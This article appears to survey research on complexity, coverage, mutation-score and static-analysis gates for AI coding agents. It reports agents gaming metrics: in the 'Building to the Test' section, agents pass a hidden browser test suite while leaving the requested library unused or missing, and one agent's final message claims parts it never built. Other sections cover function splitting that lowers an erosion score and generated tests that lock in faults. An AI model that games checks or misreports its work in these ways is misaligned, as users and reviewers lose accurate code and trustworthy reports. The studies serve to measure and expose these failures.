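On SlopCodeBench, the combined reports were associated with a loss of 1.7 points (−3.6 to +0.1). A joint statistical model of all four AI models gives an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.70 to 0.96) for passing a hidden test, which would lower a 75% chance of passing to about 71%. Counting missing results as failures raises the loss to 4.0 points, with an interval that excludes zero. Asking an agent to meet both complexity and coverage targets may therefore slightly reduce correctness.

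Chapados and colleagues point out that many failures come from misread specifications and missed edge cases in functions that are already simple, where a complexity limit cannot help. The experiments on existing code in the previous section support this well. The researchers also expect simpler code to help later, in much larger codebases. SlopCodeBench provides a modest test of this forecast, because its later stages are follow-on tasks on the agent's own code. Agents with complexity reports worked on code with almost no erosion at every stage, yet by the last one they passed about as many tests as agents whose code was heavily eroded. Chapados and colleagues consider pass rates on this benchmark close to their ceiling, but the reminder arm averaged 67 to 78%, which leaves some room for improvement.

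Two older results from weaker models fit the view that extra complexity rarely makes code more correct, though neither is strong evidence about current agents. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (2025) reports that feedback on complexity raised pass rates, most notably for GPT-3.5-turbo, with less effect on a benchmark of more varied tasks. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) compared six ways of organizing GPT-4o models into coding teams. Some produced code that was 50 to 130% more complex than others but passed no more tests.

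### Putting the pieces back together

To find out how much of the drop in erosion came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues recalculated the index as if every function called from only one place were written inside its caller (inlined). They did this for the final code in both arms, including helpers that the libraries' original developers had written.

In the worked example, suppose the first of the four new functions calls each of the other three once. Inlining puts all 17 decisions back into the first function, and the index returns to 0.56. Suppose instead that two of the three helpers did nearly the same work, and the agent merged them into one helper that the first function calls twice. The program then has 13 decisions instead of 17. Inlining puts back only the helper that is called once, which gives the first function a complexity of 10, and the index stays at 0. The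 audit therefore distinguishes a split that only moved decisions from one that also removed some.

The table shows the effect of complexity reports before and after inlining. It also shows the change in the program's total number of branches, which splitting functions does not affect.

| Benchmark and model | Change in erosion | Change after inlining | Total branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | −0.134 | −0.023 | +1% |
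| Commit0, GLM | −0.124 | −0.029 | 0% |
| Commit0, Haiku | −0.065 | −0.011 | +4% |
| Commit0, Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | −0.424 | −0.044 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | −0.527 | −0.076 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | −0.043 | −0.029 | −4% |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | −14% |

In the complexity and combined arms, 3 to 46% of the erosion difference on Commit0 remained after accounting for function splitting. On SlopCodeBench, 8 to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Haiku had so little erosion left to remove on that benchmark that its percentage means little. Most of the erosion difference therefore came from splitting functions.

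On Commit0, DeepSeek and GLM barely simplified their code, and their total branching changed by at most 4% in either arm. Luna did simplify its code, writing 16% fewer branches. On SlopCodeBench, where the agent designs the program itself and probably has more freedom to simplify, all three models wrote 14 to 21% fewer branches.

A lower branch count can still overstate how much simpler the code has become. The instructions recommend lookup tables, and a table that maps ten country codes to ten prices removes ten `if` statements. The table is usually easier to maintain than the chain of conditions, but someone still has to keep all ten entries correct.

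The audit can also understate what the agents achieved, because it treats every helper with one caller as worthless, although developers often write such helpers to name a step. Chapados and colleagues describe the audit as a sensitivity check, not an estimate of what splitting caused.

The study also used measures that the agents never saw. On SlopCodeBench, complexity reports lowered verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns, for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. The reports also raised the share of these models' code that the hidden tests ran. The benchmark's own erosion score fell too, but this adds little evidence because the score uses almost the same formula as the index. On Commit0, complexity reports had no detectable effect on the share of code that the hidden tests ran.

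The researchers read the code behind the 20 largest reductions in the DeepSeek and GLM runs. In 17 of them, the agent had divided the code into named, testable concepts. This is the best evidence that the splits were sensible, but the sample is small. The largest reductions also tend to come from the largest functions, which have more good places to split than functions just over the limit.

### Where the complexity goes

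*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (Sagenschneider, 2026) followed the total more closely. Claude Opus 4.8 added or changed sixty business rules, one after another, in a web application for a veterinary clinic. One version used the common Java framework Spring, and the other used OfficeFloor, which Sagenschneider created and maintains. Each condition had ten runs per framework.

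In one condition, code that did badly on Sagenschneider's own structural score went back to the agent for one round of refactoring, and the system then accepted it whatever its score. This is stricter than an advisory report but weaker than a gate. In another condition, the prompt contained the formula for the score. The agent was not working toward the erosion index in either condition.

| Condition | Erosion, Spring | Total complexity, Spring | Erosion, OfficeFloor | Total complexity, OfficeFloor |
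|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change requests only | 0.087 | 652 | 0.126 | 656 |
| One forced refactoring | 0.044 | 646 | 0.058 | 641 |
| Formula in the prompt | 0.008 | 642 | 0.023 | 597 |

With the formula, erosion fell by about 90% in the Spring version, while total complexity fell by less than 2%. Much of that complexity existed before the agent began. The sixty changes themselves added 4% less complexity with the formula in Spring and 19% less in OfficeFloor. So the agent wrote somewhat simpler code in OfficeFloor, but most of the improvement in erosion came from rearranging code.

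Some of the complexity also moved into code that is harder to follow. In the Spring version, the formula raised the number of classes that the framework runs automatically, without a visible call in the code, from 3 to about 11 per run. The number of duplicated lines rose from 2,206 to 2,435.

The formula and the forced refactoring affected correctness differently in the two versions. By the last twelve changes, the share of states in which every test passed had dropped from 27% to 3% in the Spring version with the formula, but had risen slightly, to 31%, with the forced refactoring. In the OfficeFloor version, it had dropped from 33% to 28% with the formula and to 17% with the refactoring. These averages over ten runs are unstable because most runs ended either near zero or fairly high. In every condition, the agent implemented at least 98% of the new rules correctly when it added them,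 and the failures came from breaking earlier rules.

The study also shows that the erosion index can be a poor guide to where refactoring is worthwhile. Without guidance, the OfficeFloor version had the higher index. Yet in the Spring version, 62% of the mass above the cutoff was in the one class that every new rule had to change, while in the OfficeFloor version none was in the corresponding class. Several rules, such as those for checksums and phone number formats, required algorithms with many branches. These algorithms add to the index even if nobody needs to edit them again, because the index doesn't account for how often a function is edited.

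In *Wily*, Shaw and Beheshti (2026) found that agents added less code when they received feedback on complexity. On 500 bug-fixing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were shown how much each candidate patch had increased complexity and could then revise it. Compared with giving the agents only test results, this reduced the growth in complexity by 10 to 27% and the growth in logical lines by 8 to 23%. The share of solved tasks fell by less than 1.3 percentage points. Splitting functions normally adds lines, so the agents must have done something else as well. But the study had no group that received only a reminder, and the Haiku result shows how much of such an effect a plain instruction can produce.

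### Gaming or good design

The delivery function `shipping` from the first section has a complexity of 4. Suppose a team sets the limit at 3. The agent can comply by moving the decision about weight into either of these helpers:

```python
def parcel_price(parcel):
    return 15 if parcel.weight > 20 else 5

def step(total, parcel):
    return total + 15 if parcel.weight > 20 else total + 5
```

Both helpers have a complexity of 2 and reduce that of `shipping` to 3. The inlining audit would inline either one back into `shipping`. But `parcel_price` corresponds to something the shop has, the price of one parcel, and a developer can test it with just a 20-kilogram parcel. To understand `step`, a developer also has to read the loop that calls it.

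A tool can count one difference, the number of values that pass between the pieces. *What extraction cannot slim, and whether function injection can* (Sagenschneider, 2026) scores a split by adding up, for each new piece, its input values, its output value, and 1 for the extra function. By this count, `parcel_price` scores 3 and `step` scores 4. Withholding such a measure would help an experimenter notice splits that leave the pieces dependent on each other, although it doesn't measure whether a name is good.

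Experienced developers disagree about how far to split functions even when no limit is enforced. Robert Martin's book *Clean Code* recommends very small functions. In *APOSD vs. Clean Code* (2025), the computer scientist John Ousterhout writes that he has significant disagreements with Martin's design advice. According to *'A Philosophy of Software Design' by John Ousterhout* (2025), a review of Ousterhout's own book, he argues that short methods are "shallow", so readers have many more interfaces to learn and gain little from each. The reviewer accepts that splitting can go too far, but defends breaking up long methods because each part can then have a clear name.

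The evidence on human developers partly supports both possibilities. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) followed about 785,000 methods in 49 projects. Methods of up to 24 lines needed less maintenance than longer ones, and in most cases large methods needed more maintenance than methods that developers had broken into helpers. The findings are observational, and developers may have split the methods that were easiest to split.

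da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They tracked the eye movements of 32 beginners who worked out what small programs would print. Each program existed in one version with a helper method and one without. On two of the eight tasks, the helper cut the time spent on the relevant lines by 70 to 79%. On three others, it raised that time by 108 to 167%. Helpers did well on tasks with some logic to hide, such as computing a factorial, and badly on trivial ones, such as the area of a square, where readers kept jumping between the call and the method. The readers were novices and the programs tiny, but the agent in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment also gained from some splits and lost from others.

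"Gaming" is therefore a poor general label for splitting functions. If a team wants shorter functions with clear names, the agents in the Chapados study mostly delivered them. If it wants less complicated programs, the erosion index greatly exaggerated the improvement, and two of the four models made almost none on Commit0. If it wants code that agents can extend more reliably, the study found no gain within the few stages it covered.

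### When the pressure increases

None of these experiments used a gate that rejected all code over a complexity limit. Such a gate would also apply to functions that cannot be split well.

In a study of extraction, Sagenschneider examined 168,466 Java methods of 26 lines or more, all written before AI coding assistants came into general use. A tool could not split 22.9% of them into pieces of at most 25 lines if each piece had one exit, returned at most one value and took at most five parameters. Nearly half of the methods it could not split contain early returns that a developer could restructure. For about a quarter of the 22.9%, neither extraction nor Sagenschneider's own framework worked, and a third of that group are long only because they contain tables of data.

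These figures concern a length limit, but one of the paper's examples would also fail a strict complexity limit. The method checks an order step by step and returns as soon as it finds a problem, such as an order with no lines or an inactive customer. It contains eight such conditions, so its complexity is 9. Most developers would find it easy to read from top to bottom. It passes a limit of 10 but fails the limit of 6 that Chapados and colleagues used, even though their instructions to the agent recommend this style for simplifying nested code.

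Refactoring toward a score can also break programs, especially bad ones. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had a small open model refactor 24,620 contest programs twice, once using its own judgment and once with access to CodeScene's analyzer and instructions to continue until the analyzer found no more problems. The model could not see the tests. Borg works at CodeScene.

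With the analyzer, the agent made more structural changes and fewer cosmetic ones. The share of refactorings that passed the tests and raised the CodeHealth score rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. Since the agent was working toward that same score, the gain is better evidence of compliance than of maintainability. The agent also introduced new problems with coupling (dependence between parts of the code) and used three to five times as many tokens. A complexity gate would most often flag programs with low initial scores, below 4.9 in C++ and 7.1 in Python. For these programs, the analyzer lowered the success rate because more of the refactored versions failed their tests.

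Repeated attempts may not help either. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor 60 small Java codebases that were already fairly clean. Cognitive complexity and analyzer warnings dropped sharply after the first request and then barely changed, but the agents kept editing, and coupling between classes kept rising. The requests contained no measurements, so agents with a clear target might stop sooner. Still, if a function exceeds its complexity limit after a first serious cleanup, asking the agent to try again may increase coupling without simplifying the code much further.

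## Coverage and required tests: running code without checking it

Complexity limits mostly change how code is arranged, and a team that enforces one usually relies on tests to confirm that the agent broke nothing. Many teams also require each change to include tests, which must all pass and together run a minimum share of the lines. An agent can meet all of these requirements with tests that would miss almost any wrong result.

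### From running a line to checking it

Suppose the shop from the first section gives full refunds through the thirtieth day after delivery and no refunds after that.

```python
def refund(price, days):
    if days > 30:
        return 0
    return price
```

Mutation testing tools put each deliberate fault into its own copy of the code, called a mutant. Five mutants of `refund` would each make one of these changes: replace `>` with `>=`, replace `>` with `<`, change 30 to 31, return 1 instead of 0, or return 0 instead of the price. For an item that costs 50, the table shows what happens as an agent improves its tests.

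| Tests | Lines run | Branches run | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the function for days 10 and 60, check nothing | 100% | 100% | 0 of 5 |
| Same calls, check that each returns something | 100% | 100% | 0 of 5 |
| Same calls, check that the refunds are 50 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Also check that the refund on day 30 is 50 | 100% | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| Also check that the refund on day 31 is 0 | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |

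Coverage reaches its maximum in the first row, so a coverage gate gives the agent no reason to write any of the later tests. Requiring branch coverage as well would not help here. The tests in the third row check real results but miss two mutants, because each gives a wrong refund on only one day.

Models leave out such boundary cases in practice. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, asked Llama 3.3 for tests of a function that checks dates. For months with 30 days, the model commonly tested day 0, which is invalid, and days well inside the month. It often left out day 1, the only day that reveals a mutant in which `<` has become `<=`. In an extreme case from the same set of Java exercises, generated tests ran every line and branch of a program, enough to pass any line or branch coverage gate, but caught only 4% of the mutants.

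### What agents' tests check

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified the test code in 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Checks counted as strong if they compared a result with an expected value or looked for a particular error, type or item. Test code counted as weak if it had no checks, or if it only checked that a result existed, a condition was true, the code had called a mock, or the output matched a stored copy.

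The share of newly created test files with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Of all changes to test files, 80.2% had weak checks or none, but that figure includes edits to files that may already have had good checks, so the figures for new files are better evidence.

Even the figures for new files may make the tests look worse than they are. The classification relies on text patterns and counts as weak any file that only checks whether conditions are true. The test that Wang and colleagues' date checker needed, `assertTrue(validDate("04-01-2025"))`, would count as weak, although the function returns only true or false and there is nothing more to check. On the other hand, a check that counts as strong can compare a result with the wrong value. The pull requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from older agents, and Banik and colleagues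 did not know what the users had asked for.

Still, a rule that every change must include tests would have accepted all of these files. Human reviewers may provide some of the pressure for stronger checks that such a rule lacks. After adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and several other factors, Banik and colleagues found that the odds of maintainers merging a pull request were 1.28 times as high if its tests combined several kinds of strong check.

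Tests written by more recent models often check results, but coverage is still a poor guide to how well they do so. For *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten model configurations write tests for 100 small Python classes, using four prompts. The share of test suites that ran to completion ranged from 16.5% to 77.8%, and for three configurations most suites did not run. Among the suites that did run, median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt.

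The low completion rates are weak evidence of how well coding agents would do. The models in this study could not run their tests, and most of the Claude models' failures came from a class name that was capitalized incorrectly in the prompt. An agent would normally see the resulting error and fix it.

Average mutation scores among the completed suites ranged from 84 to 96%, similar to the 88% for human-written tests, so most of these tests did check results. But the correlation between mutation score and line coverage was only 0.11, partly because coverage varied so little. Most of these suites would have passed an 80% coverage gate, whatever their mutation score. Requiring a minimum number of tests would have been no better, since suites with more tests tended to catch a slightly smaller share of mutants.

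### Whether the scores predict real bugs

In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage was a weak guide to how many mutants a test suite caught when they compared suites of the same size. Mutants are artificial, so a good mutation score is also only a proxy for catching real bugs. Papadakis and colleagues later found a similarly weak link between mutation scores and real bugs caught, again for suites of the same size. Both studies dealt mainly with human-written tests.

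*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated these analyses for tests written by models. The study used 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug, each in its buggy and fixed versions. Eleven models, some both with and without reasoning, wrote tests for both versions, 101,123 in total. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

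When the models worked from the fixed code, both metrics predicted which models were better at detecting bugs. Across the 13 model configurations, the share of bugs detected had a correlation of 0.86 with both average branch coverage and average mutation score. Holding the number of tests constant lowered these correlations only a little in most cases.

Within a single model, the same correlations were weak, and those for coverage were typically below 0.2. A team's gate usually checks many changes by the same agent. Coverage may therefore help the team choose an agent, but it is much less useful for deciding which of that agent's pull requests to accept. The study also compared different methods within each model, rather than forcing a model to raise the coverage of a particular method, so it does not measure how a gate that does this would affect bug detection.

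When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was only weakly correlated with bug detection in every comparison, including the one between models. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for this case because mutation testing starts from tests that all pass. Tests that expose the bug fail on the buggy code, so the researchers would have had to remove them first.

One example shows why coverage stops being a reliable measure of test quality. A method in a Java library should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same content, even if their types differ. The buggy version returned false whenever the types differed. A model wrote a test that expected true when it was given the fixed code, but expected false for the same two values when it was given the buggy code. Both tests run the comparison, but only the first can detect the bug.

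A gate on new agent code is closer to the buggy case, because nobody has established that the code is correct. The match is imperfect, since a coding agent usually has a description of what the user wants, while the models in this study saw only code. The bug-free case better matches work such as adding tests before an agent refactors a program that has run reliably for years. Coverage and mutation scores should be more informative there, although the weak correlations within a single model still apply.

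### Tests that lock in a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests treat a fault as correct behavior. They inserted small faults in and around the functions changed by 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect.

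Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and wrote a test to cover the changed lines. It could revise the test for up to six turns, until the test passed and ran those lines. An agent gets similar feedback from a coverage gate, except that here the model could change only the test. The researchers ran each final test on both the faulty code and the correct code.

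| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code, so it locks in the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Test generators normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would discard every test that reveals a fault. The table includes fault-revealing tests only because the researchers also kept tests that still failed when the model ran out of turns. Of the tests that pass, 11 to 29%, depending on the project, assert the faulty behavior as correct, and the rest don't detect the fault.

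In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call raised this error, so it passed. It also covered the changed lines and contained what Banik and colleagues would classify as a strong check.

Such tests can stay in a project for a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults and their tests forward through up to 49 of the projects' later pull requests. At the end, 83 to 91% of the tests still passed only with the fault in place. Almost all the others dropped out because a developer had rewritten the faulty code. At some later point, the projects' own tests would have exposed 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6 to 8% in the other two projects.

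Every trial in this experiment began with a fault that the existing tests had missed, so the percentages do not show how often agents' tests lock in faults in everyday work. The researchers also used a single small model that worked from the code rather than from a statement of what the code should do. A coding agent that sees its own test fail may realize that the code is wrong and fix it. The experiment does show that a test that protects a mistake can satisfy the requirement to run the new lines and pass, just as a test that protects the right behavior can.

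### Replacing coverage with a mutation score

A mutation-score gate would close the loophole in the first two rows of the refund table, because an agent can catch those mutants only by checking results. But as the 20-kilogram parcel example in the first section showed, the test with the best mutation score can preserve a mistake, and a gate may even require such a test.

Suppose the agent had written `days >= 30`, so that customers lose their refund a day too early. A standard mutant of this function replaces `>=` with `>`, which makes the function correct. A test catches that mutant only if it passes on the faulty function and fails on the correct one, so the agent can get a perfect mutation score only by writing a test that expects the wrong behavior.

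The same is true of any bug that a single standard mutation would repair. Many real bugs need larger fixes, so the conflict will often be less direct. A mutation-score gate may also help the agent find the bug. To catch the mutant, the agent has to decide what the refund on day 30 should be, and if it remembers the shop's rule, it may notice that the code is wrong. A coverage gate doesn't require that decision. None of the experiments here measured how often an agent under a mutation-score gate fixes the code and how often it writes a test that expects the wrong result.

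Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026, *TestSuiteBench*) had agents write complete test suites for 165 command-line programs from detailed specifications, without showing them the code. The researchers had prepared an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking one requirement.

| Model | Mutants caught | Tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
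|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The last column comes from a separate task in which the models wrote the programs themselves from the same specifications. The better models could implement most of a specification, and nearly all of their tests were valid, but the tests missed about half or more of the mutants. Uncertainty about the specification does not seem to explain the missed mutants. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

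Some tests left out combinations of inputs. One program had to search several files at once, and a mutant of it ignored every file after the first. Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed the fault. Other tests checked too little. One mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell, and Claude Opus 5's test requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned certain commands.

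These scores are far below the 84 to 96% in Al-Ahmad and colleagues' study, but the figures are not comparable. The models in that study could see the code of a small class, and the mutants came from a standard tool. Egashira and colleagues designed their mutants to be hard to catch by accident, and 73% of them failed exactly one test in the reference suite. A threshold of 80% could therefore be easy to meet with one set of mutants and unattainable with another. A team that moves from coverage to mutation scores has to choose the threshold for its tool and codebase.

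Agents would probably score higher if the gate's output listed the mutants their tests had missed. Wang and colleagues repeatedly gave Llama 3.3 this information and reached mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of short Java programs. But these mutants come from the existing code, and the method keeps only tests that pass on that code. Tests written from a specification don't copy the code's mistakes, but they leave many gaps. Feedback on missed mutants fills those gaps, but the resulting tests may treat the code's existing bugs as correct behavior.

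Having a different agent write the required tests can provide some of both benefits. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested this on three small services with 46 deliberately inserted faults. Tests by a verifying agent with a fresh context caught more of the faults than tests by the agent that built the software (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). The verifier occasionally wrote an incorrect test. Using a verifier from another provider did not improve detection further.

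The builder's programs were correct before the researchers inserted the faults. The experiment therefore shows that the builder's tests had gaps, but it doesn't show that separate tests avoid treating the builder's own mistakes as correct behavior. Sion and April expect that they would, as long as the verifier does not inherit the builder's reading of the specification.

Sion and April also propose that a person approve in advance what the tests must show, such as that they catch every mutant of the code that checks a user's permissions. The building agent would see examples of failures but not the tests. The mutation score would then measure the quality of the hidden tests, so the agent could not raise it by adding its own. They did not try out this part of the proposal.

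### A perfect score without the library

Most metric gates depend on a simpler requirement that the tests still pass. An agent may shorten functions or remove warnings as long as no test fails. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examines what a passing test suite guarantees when the tests are good and the agent can run them while it works.

In one experiment, agents received a working data table built with the web framework React and had to write a reusable library with the same behavior in Angular, another web framework. The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5. A suite of 222 browser tests compared the new table with the original. The agents could not read the tests, and when they had access to the suite, they saw only the test names and whether each test passed.

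A library has no user interface, so the tests ran on a small demonstration app that was supposed to use the library. The agents could therefore pass the tests without building what the user had asked for. For instance, an agent could write the sorting code directly in the demo and leave the library's sorting code unused or never write it.

Ma and colleagues therefore audited four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the demo used the library's code or its own copy. The agents never saw this audit, so it served as a withheld measure. Each model had three runs in each condition, for 18 runs in total.

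| Access to the tests | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs with unused or missing parts | GPT: tests passed | GPT: runs with unused or missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Available, described as an aid and not the goal | 222 each time | 0 of 3 | 161 to 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Available, without that warning | 222 each time | 2 of 3 | 221 to 222 | 3 of 3 |

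Without the tests, the agents built real libraries with many behaviors missing. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221 of the 222 tests, but 7 of the 12 left at least one part of the library unused or missing. One GPT run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but the agent's final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the reusable parts it had delivered.

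To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing and reran the tests. All 29 resizing tests still passed in a GPT run with an unused library, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run where the demo used the library. Both runs had originally passed all 222 tests.

The suite's tests were valid, since a correct library would have passed all of them, but they did not check whether the behavior came from the library. Still, in four of the six Claude runs with access to the tests, the agent passed all 222 and every audited part of the library was in use, so these higher-scoring libraries did more of what the user wanted than those built without the tests.

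Even these four runs left out things that the suite did not measure. When Claude had no access to the tests, it wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run and included the file needed to publish the library. It did neither in any of the six runs with access. Having a ready-made suite may explain why Claude wrote no tests of its own, but the library's future developers would have had no tests inside the library.

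The agents could finish without passing the test suite, and one GPT agent did. It built a real library without ever running the tests, and the library passed 161 of them when the researchers scored it later. The experiment also covers only one task, with three runs per condition, so it shows that this failure can happen with current kinds of tools but not how common it is.

A coverage report might have helped in some of these runs. The demo left parts of the library unused, so a report on the library's files would probably have shown that most of those lines never ran. Low coverage is good evidence that no test checks the code. But an agent could raise the percentage with tests that call the unused code and check nothing, so high coverage is poor evidence of checking, and reading the report is more useful than enforcing a percentage. A coverage report also can't flag a library that the agent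 never wrote.

### Weak tests record less breakage

*SWE-Prometheus* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with the broader job of making existing projects easier to test, maintain and install. The researchers rated each project from 1 to 5 on six dimensions before and after the agent's work. They then calculated the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, where 0 means no change and 1 means top ratings on all six dimensions.

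For comparison, the researchers also applied a fixed template to ten of the projects without looking at the code, adding files such as an automatic test workflow. The template's average score was 0.27, higher than the scores of two of the ten models on the same projects. In one project, the template's workflow was set up to run a linter and the tests, but the only test was `assert True`, which can never fail. The test passed and the rating for tests rose, while a separate run of the linter still found 117 errors. This project would meet a requirement to have passing tests.

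Wu and colleagues also checked how often the agents broke existing behavior. For most projects, they had tests that recorded what the program did before the agent's changes, and they reran those tests afterward. They then inserted faults into the code to see whether the tests would catch them.

| Quality of the behavior tests | Projects | Recorded breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Caught inserted faults | 24 | 13% |
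| Missed inserted faults | 27 | 8% |
| Vacuous | 3 | 0% |

The agents appeared safest in the projects with the worst tests, probably because those tests missed some of the damage. Wu and colleagues also favor this explanation. If agents broke behavior equally often in all of these projects, the tests in the second row missed more than a third of the breakage that the better tests would have caught. The agents' improvement scores barely differed between the three groups, so there is no sign that they worked more carefully where the tests were weak.

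The researchers did not assign good and bad tests to projects at random, so the projects with weak tests may also be simpler and therefore harder to break. Only three projects had vacuous tests. Still, a finding that an agent's changes "broke nothing" depends on how much the tests could have detected.

Weak tests affect the evidence on every other metric. Researchers and teams that let an agent simplify functions or clear analyzer warnings often accept a change if the existing tests pass. If those tests are weak, a change can improve the metric and break the program without any recorded breakage. Running mutation testing on the existing tests before the agent starts, when it has not yet been able to change them, would at least show how much damage they could detect.

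## Static-analysis rules: fewer warnings and their effect on other qualities

Some static-analysis rules describe a defect directly. For example, the Python analyzer Pylint warns about a network request with no time limit, because the program could wait forever. Other rules are only proxies, such as Pylint's requirement that every function have a description at the top. The delivery function `shipping` would satisfy it with `"""Calculate shipping."""`, which adds nothing to the function's name. Fixing either violation lowers the warning count by one, so a team can't tell from the count alone which kind of improvement it got.

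### How an analyzer loop works

In an analyzer loop, a model first writes a program. A script runs the analyzer on it and prompts the model for a revision, including the warnings in the prompt. The script then scans the revision and either keeps or rejects it. The loop ends when no warnings remain or after a fixed number of rounds.

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, built such a loop for GPT-4o and tried it on 470 Python tasks. Their script ran Pylint and the security analyzer Bandit. Each security warning had a severity of 10, 20 or 30, and every other warning had a severity of 3. The script scored each version of a program as follows:

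- If the program passes all its tests, the score is minus the sum of the severities.
- If it fails any test, the score is minus infinity.

The script ran for up to ten rounds and kept a revision only if it scored at least as high as the current version. It therefore discarded any revision that broke a working program, however many warnings the revision had cleared.

One of the paper's own examples shows why the loop needs this rule. A function counts the rows of a table in an SQLite database, and Bandit warns that an attacker who controls the table's name could insert commands into the query. These lines show the query before and after GPT-4o's revision:

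```python
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Blyth and colleagues describe the warning as resolved. But SQLite accepts a placeholder such as `?` only for a value, not for a table name, so the new query always fails. The function then catches the error, prints a message and returns no count. A test that counts the rows of a real table would catch this failure, but a loop without tests would keep the revision.

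The rule does not protect programs that already fail their tests, because both versions then score minus infinity and the script keeps the one with the lower total severity. About 62% of GPT-4o's first attempts failed their tests, so the rule initially protected only the other 38%.

This loop is stricter than an advisory report because the script requires another attempt and can reject the result. But the script doesn't reject code for warnings that remain after the last round. The same is true of the other loops in this section.

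### The easiest warnings disappear first

The table shows the results when GPT-4o saw all of a program's warnings at once.

| Programs with at least one warning about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, such as names and missing descriptions | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| Reliability | 54.6% | 10.8% |
| Security | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Maintainability, such as redundant branches | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Likely errors | 20.4% | 14.5% |

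The share of programs with readability warnings fell by about 72 percentage points, and the share with likely errors fell by about 6. The share with likely errors started lower, but its relative drop was also much smaller, at 29% compared with 85%. Both kinds of warning had a severity of 3 and the model saw all of them, so priority does not explain the difference.

GPT-4o cleared 83 to 89% of the warnings about missing descriptions, which adding any description clears. It did worse on warnings that can only be fixed by knowing what the program should do or where it will run. The most common remaining error was a failed import, but Pylint also reports this error when a library isn't installed on the machine running the analysis, so some of these errors may not have been faults in the code. Ease of fixing doesn't fully explain which warnings remained, because the most common one overall was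 about naming style, which should be easy to fix.

The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 38.2% to 47.8%, but this is weak evidence that clearing warnings makes code more correct, because the script also gave the model details of any test failures. The paper describes only one set of tests, which both guided the loop and measured correctness, so the researchers had no held-out tests to confirm the gain. About 5% of the revision rounds introduced a new security problem.

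*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw et al., 2026) separated the effect of the analyzer from that of the tests by running the checks in sequence. The tool first has GPT-4o mini repair a Java program until it compiles, because the other checks can't run before then. The model next tries to fix failures in the tests supplied with the task, then warnings from PMD. Finally, the tool generates more tests and, once they all pass, uses mutation testing to find gaps in them.

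On 164 short tasks, 71.7% of the first drafts passed held-out tests. The rate rose to 76.4% after the compiler stage and 79.51% after the supplied tests. The analyzer stage raised it only to 79.57%, and the generated tests then brought it to 80.9%. Clearing PMD warnings therefore had almost no effect on correctness once the program had been through the supplied tests. Ravi and colleagues do not report how many warnings the model cleared, so their results don't show whether the analyzer stage improved the code in other ways.

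### Equal budgets

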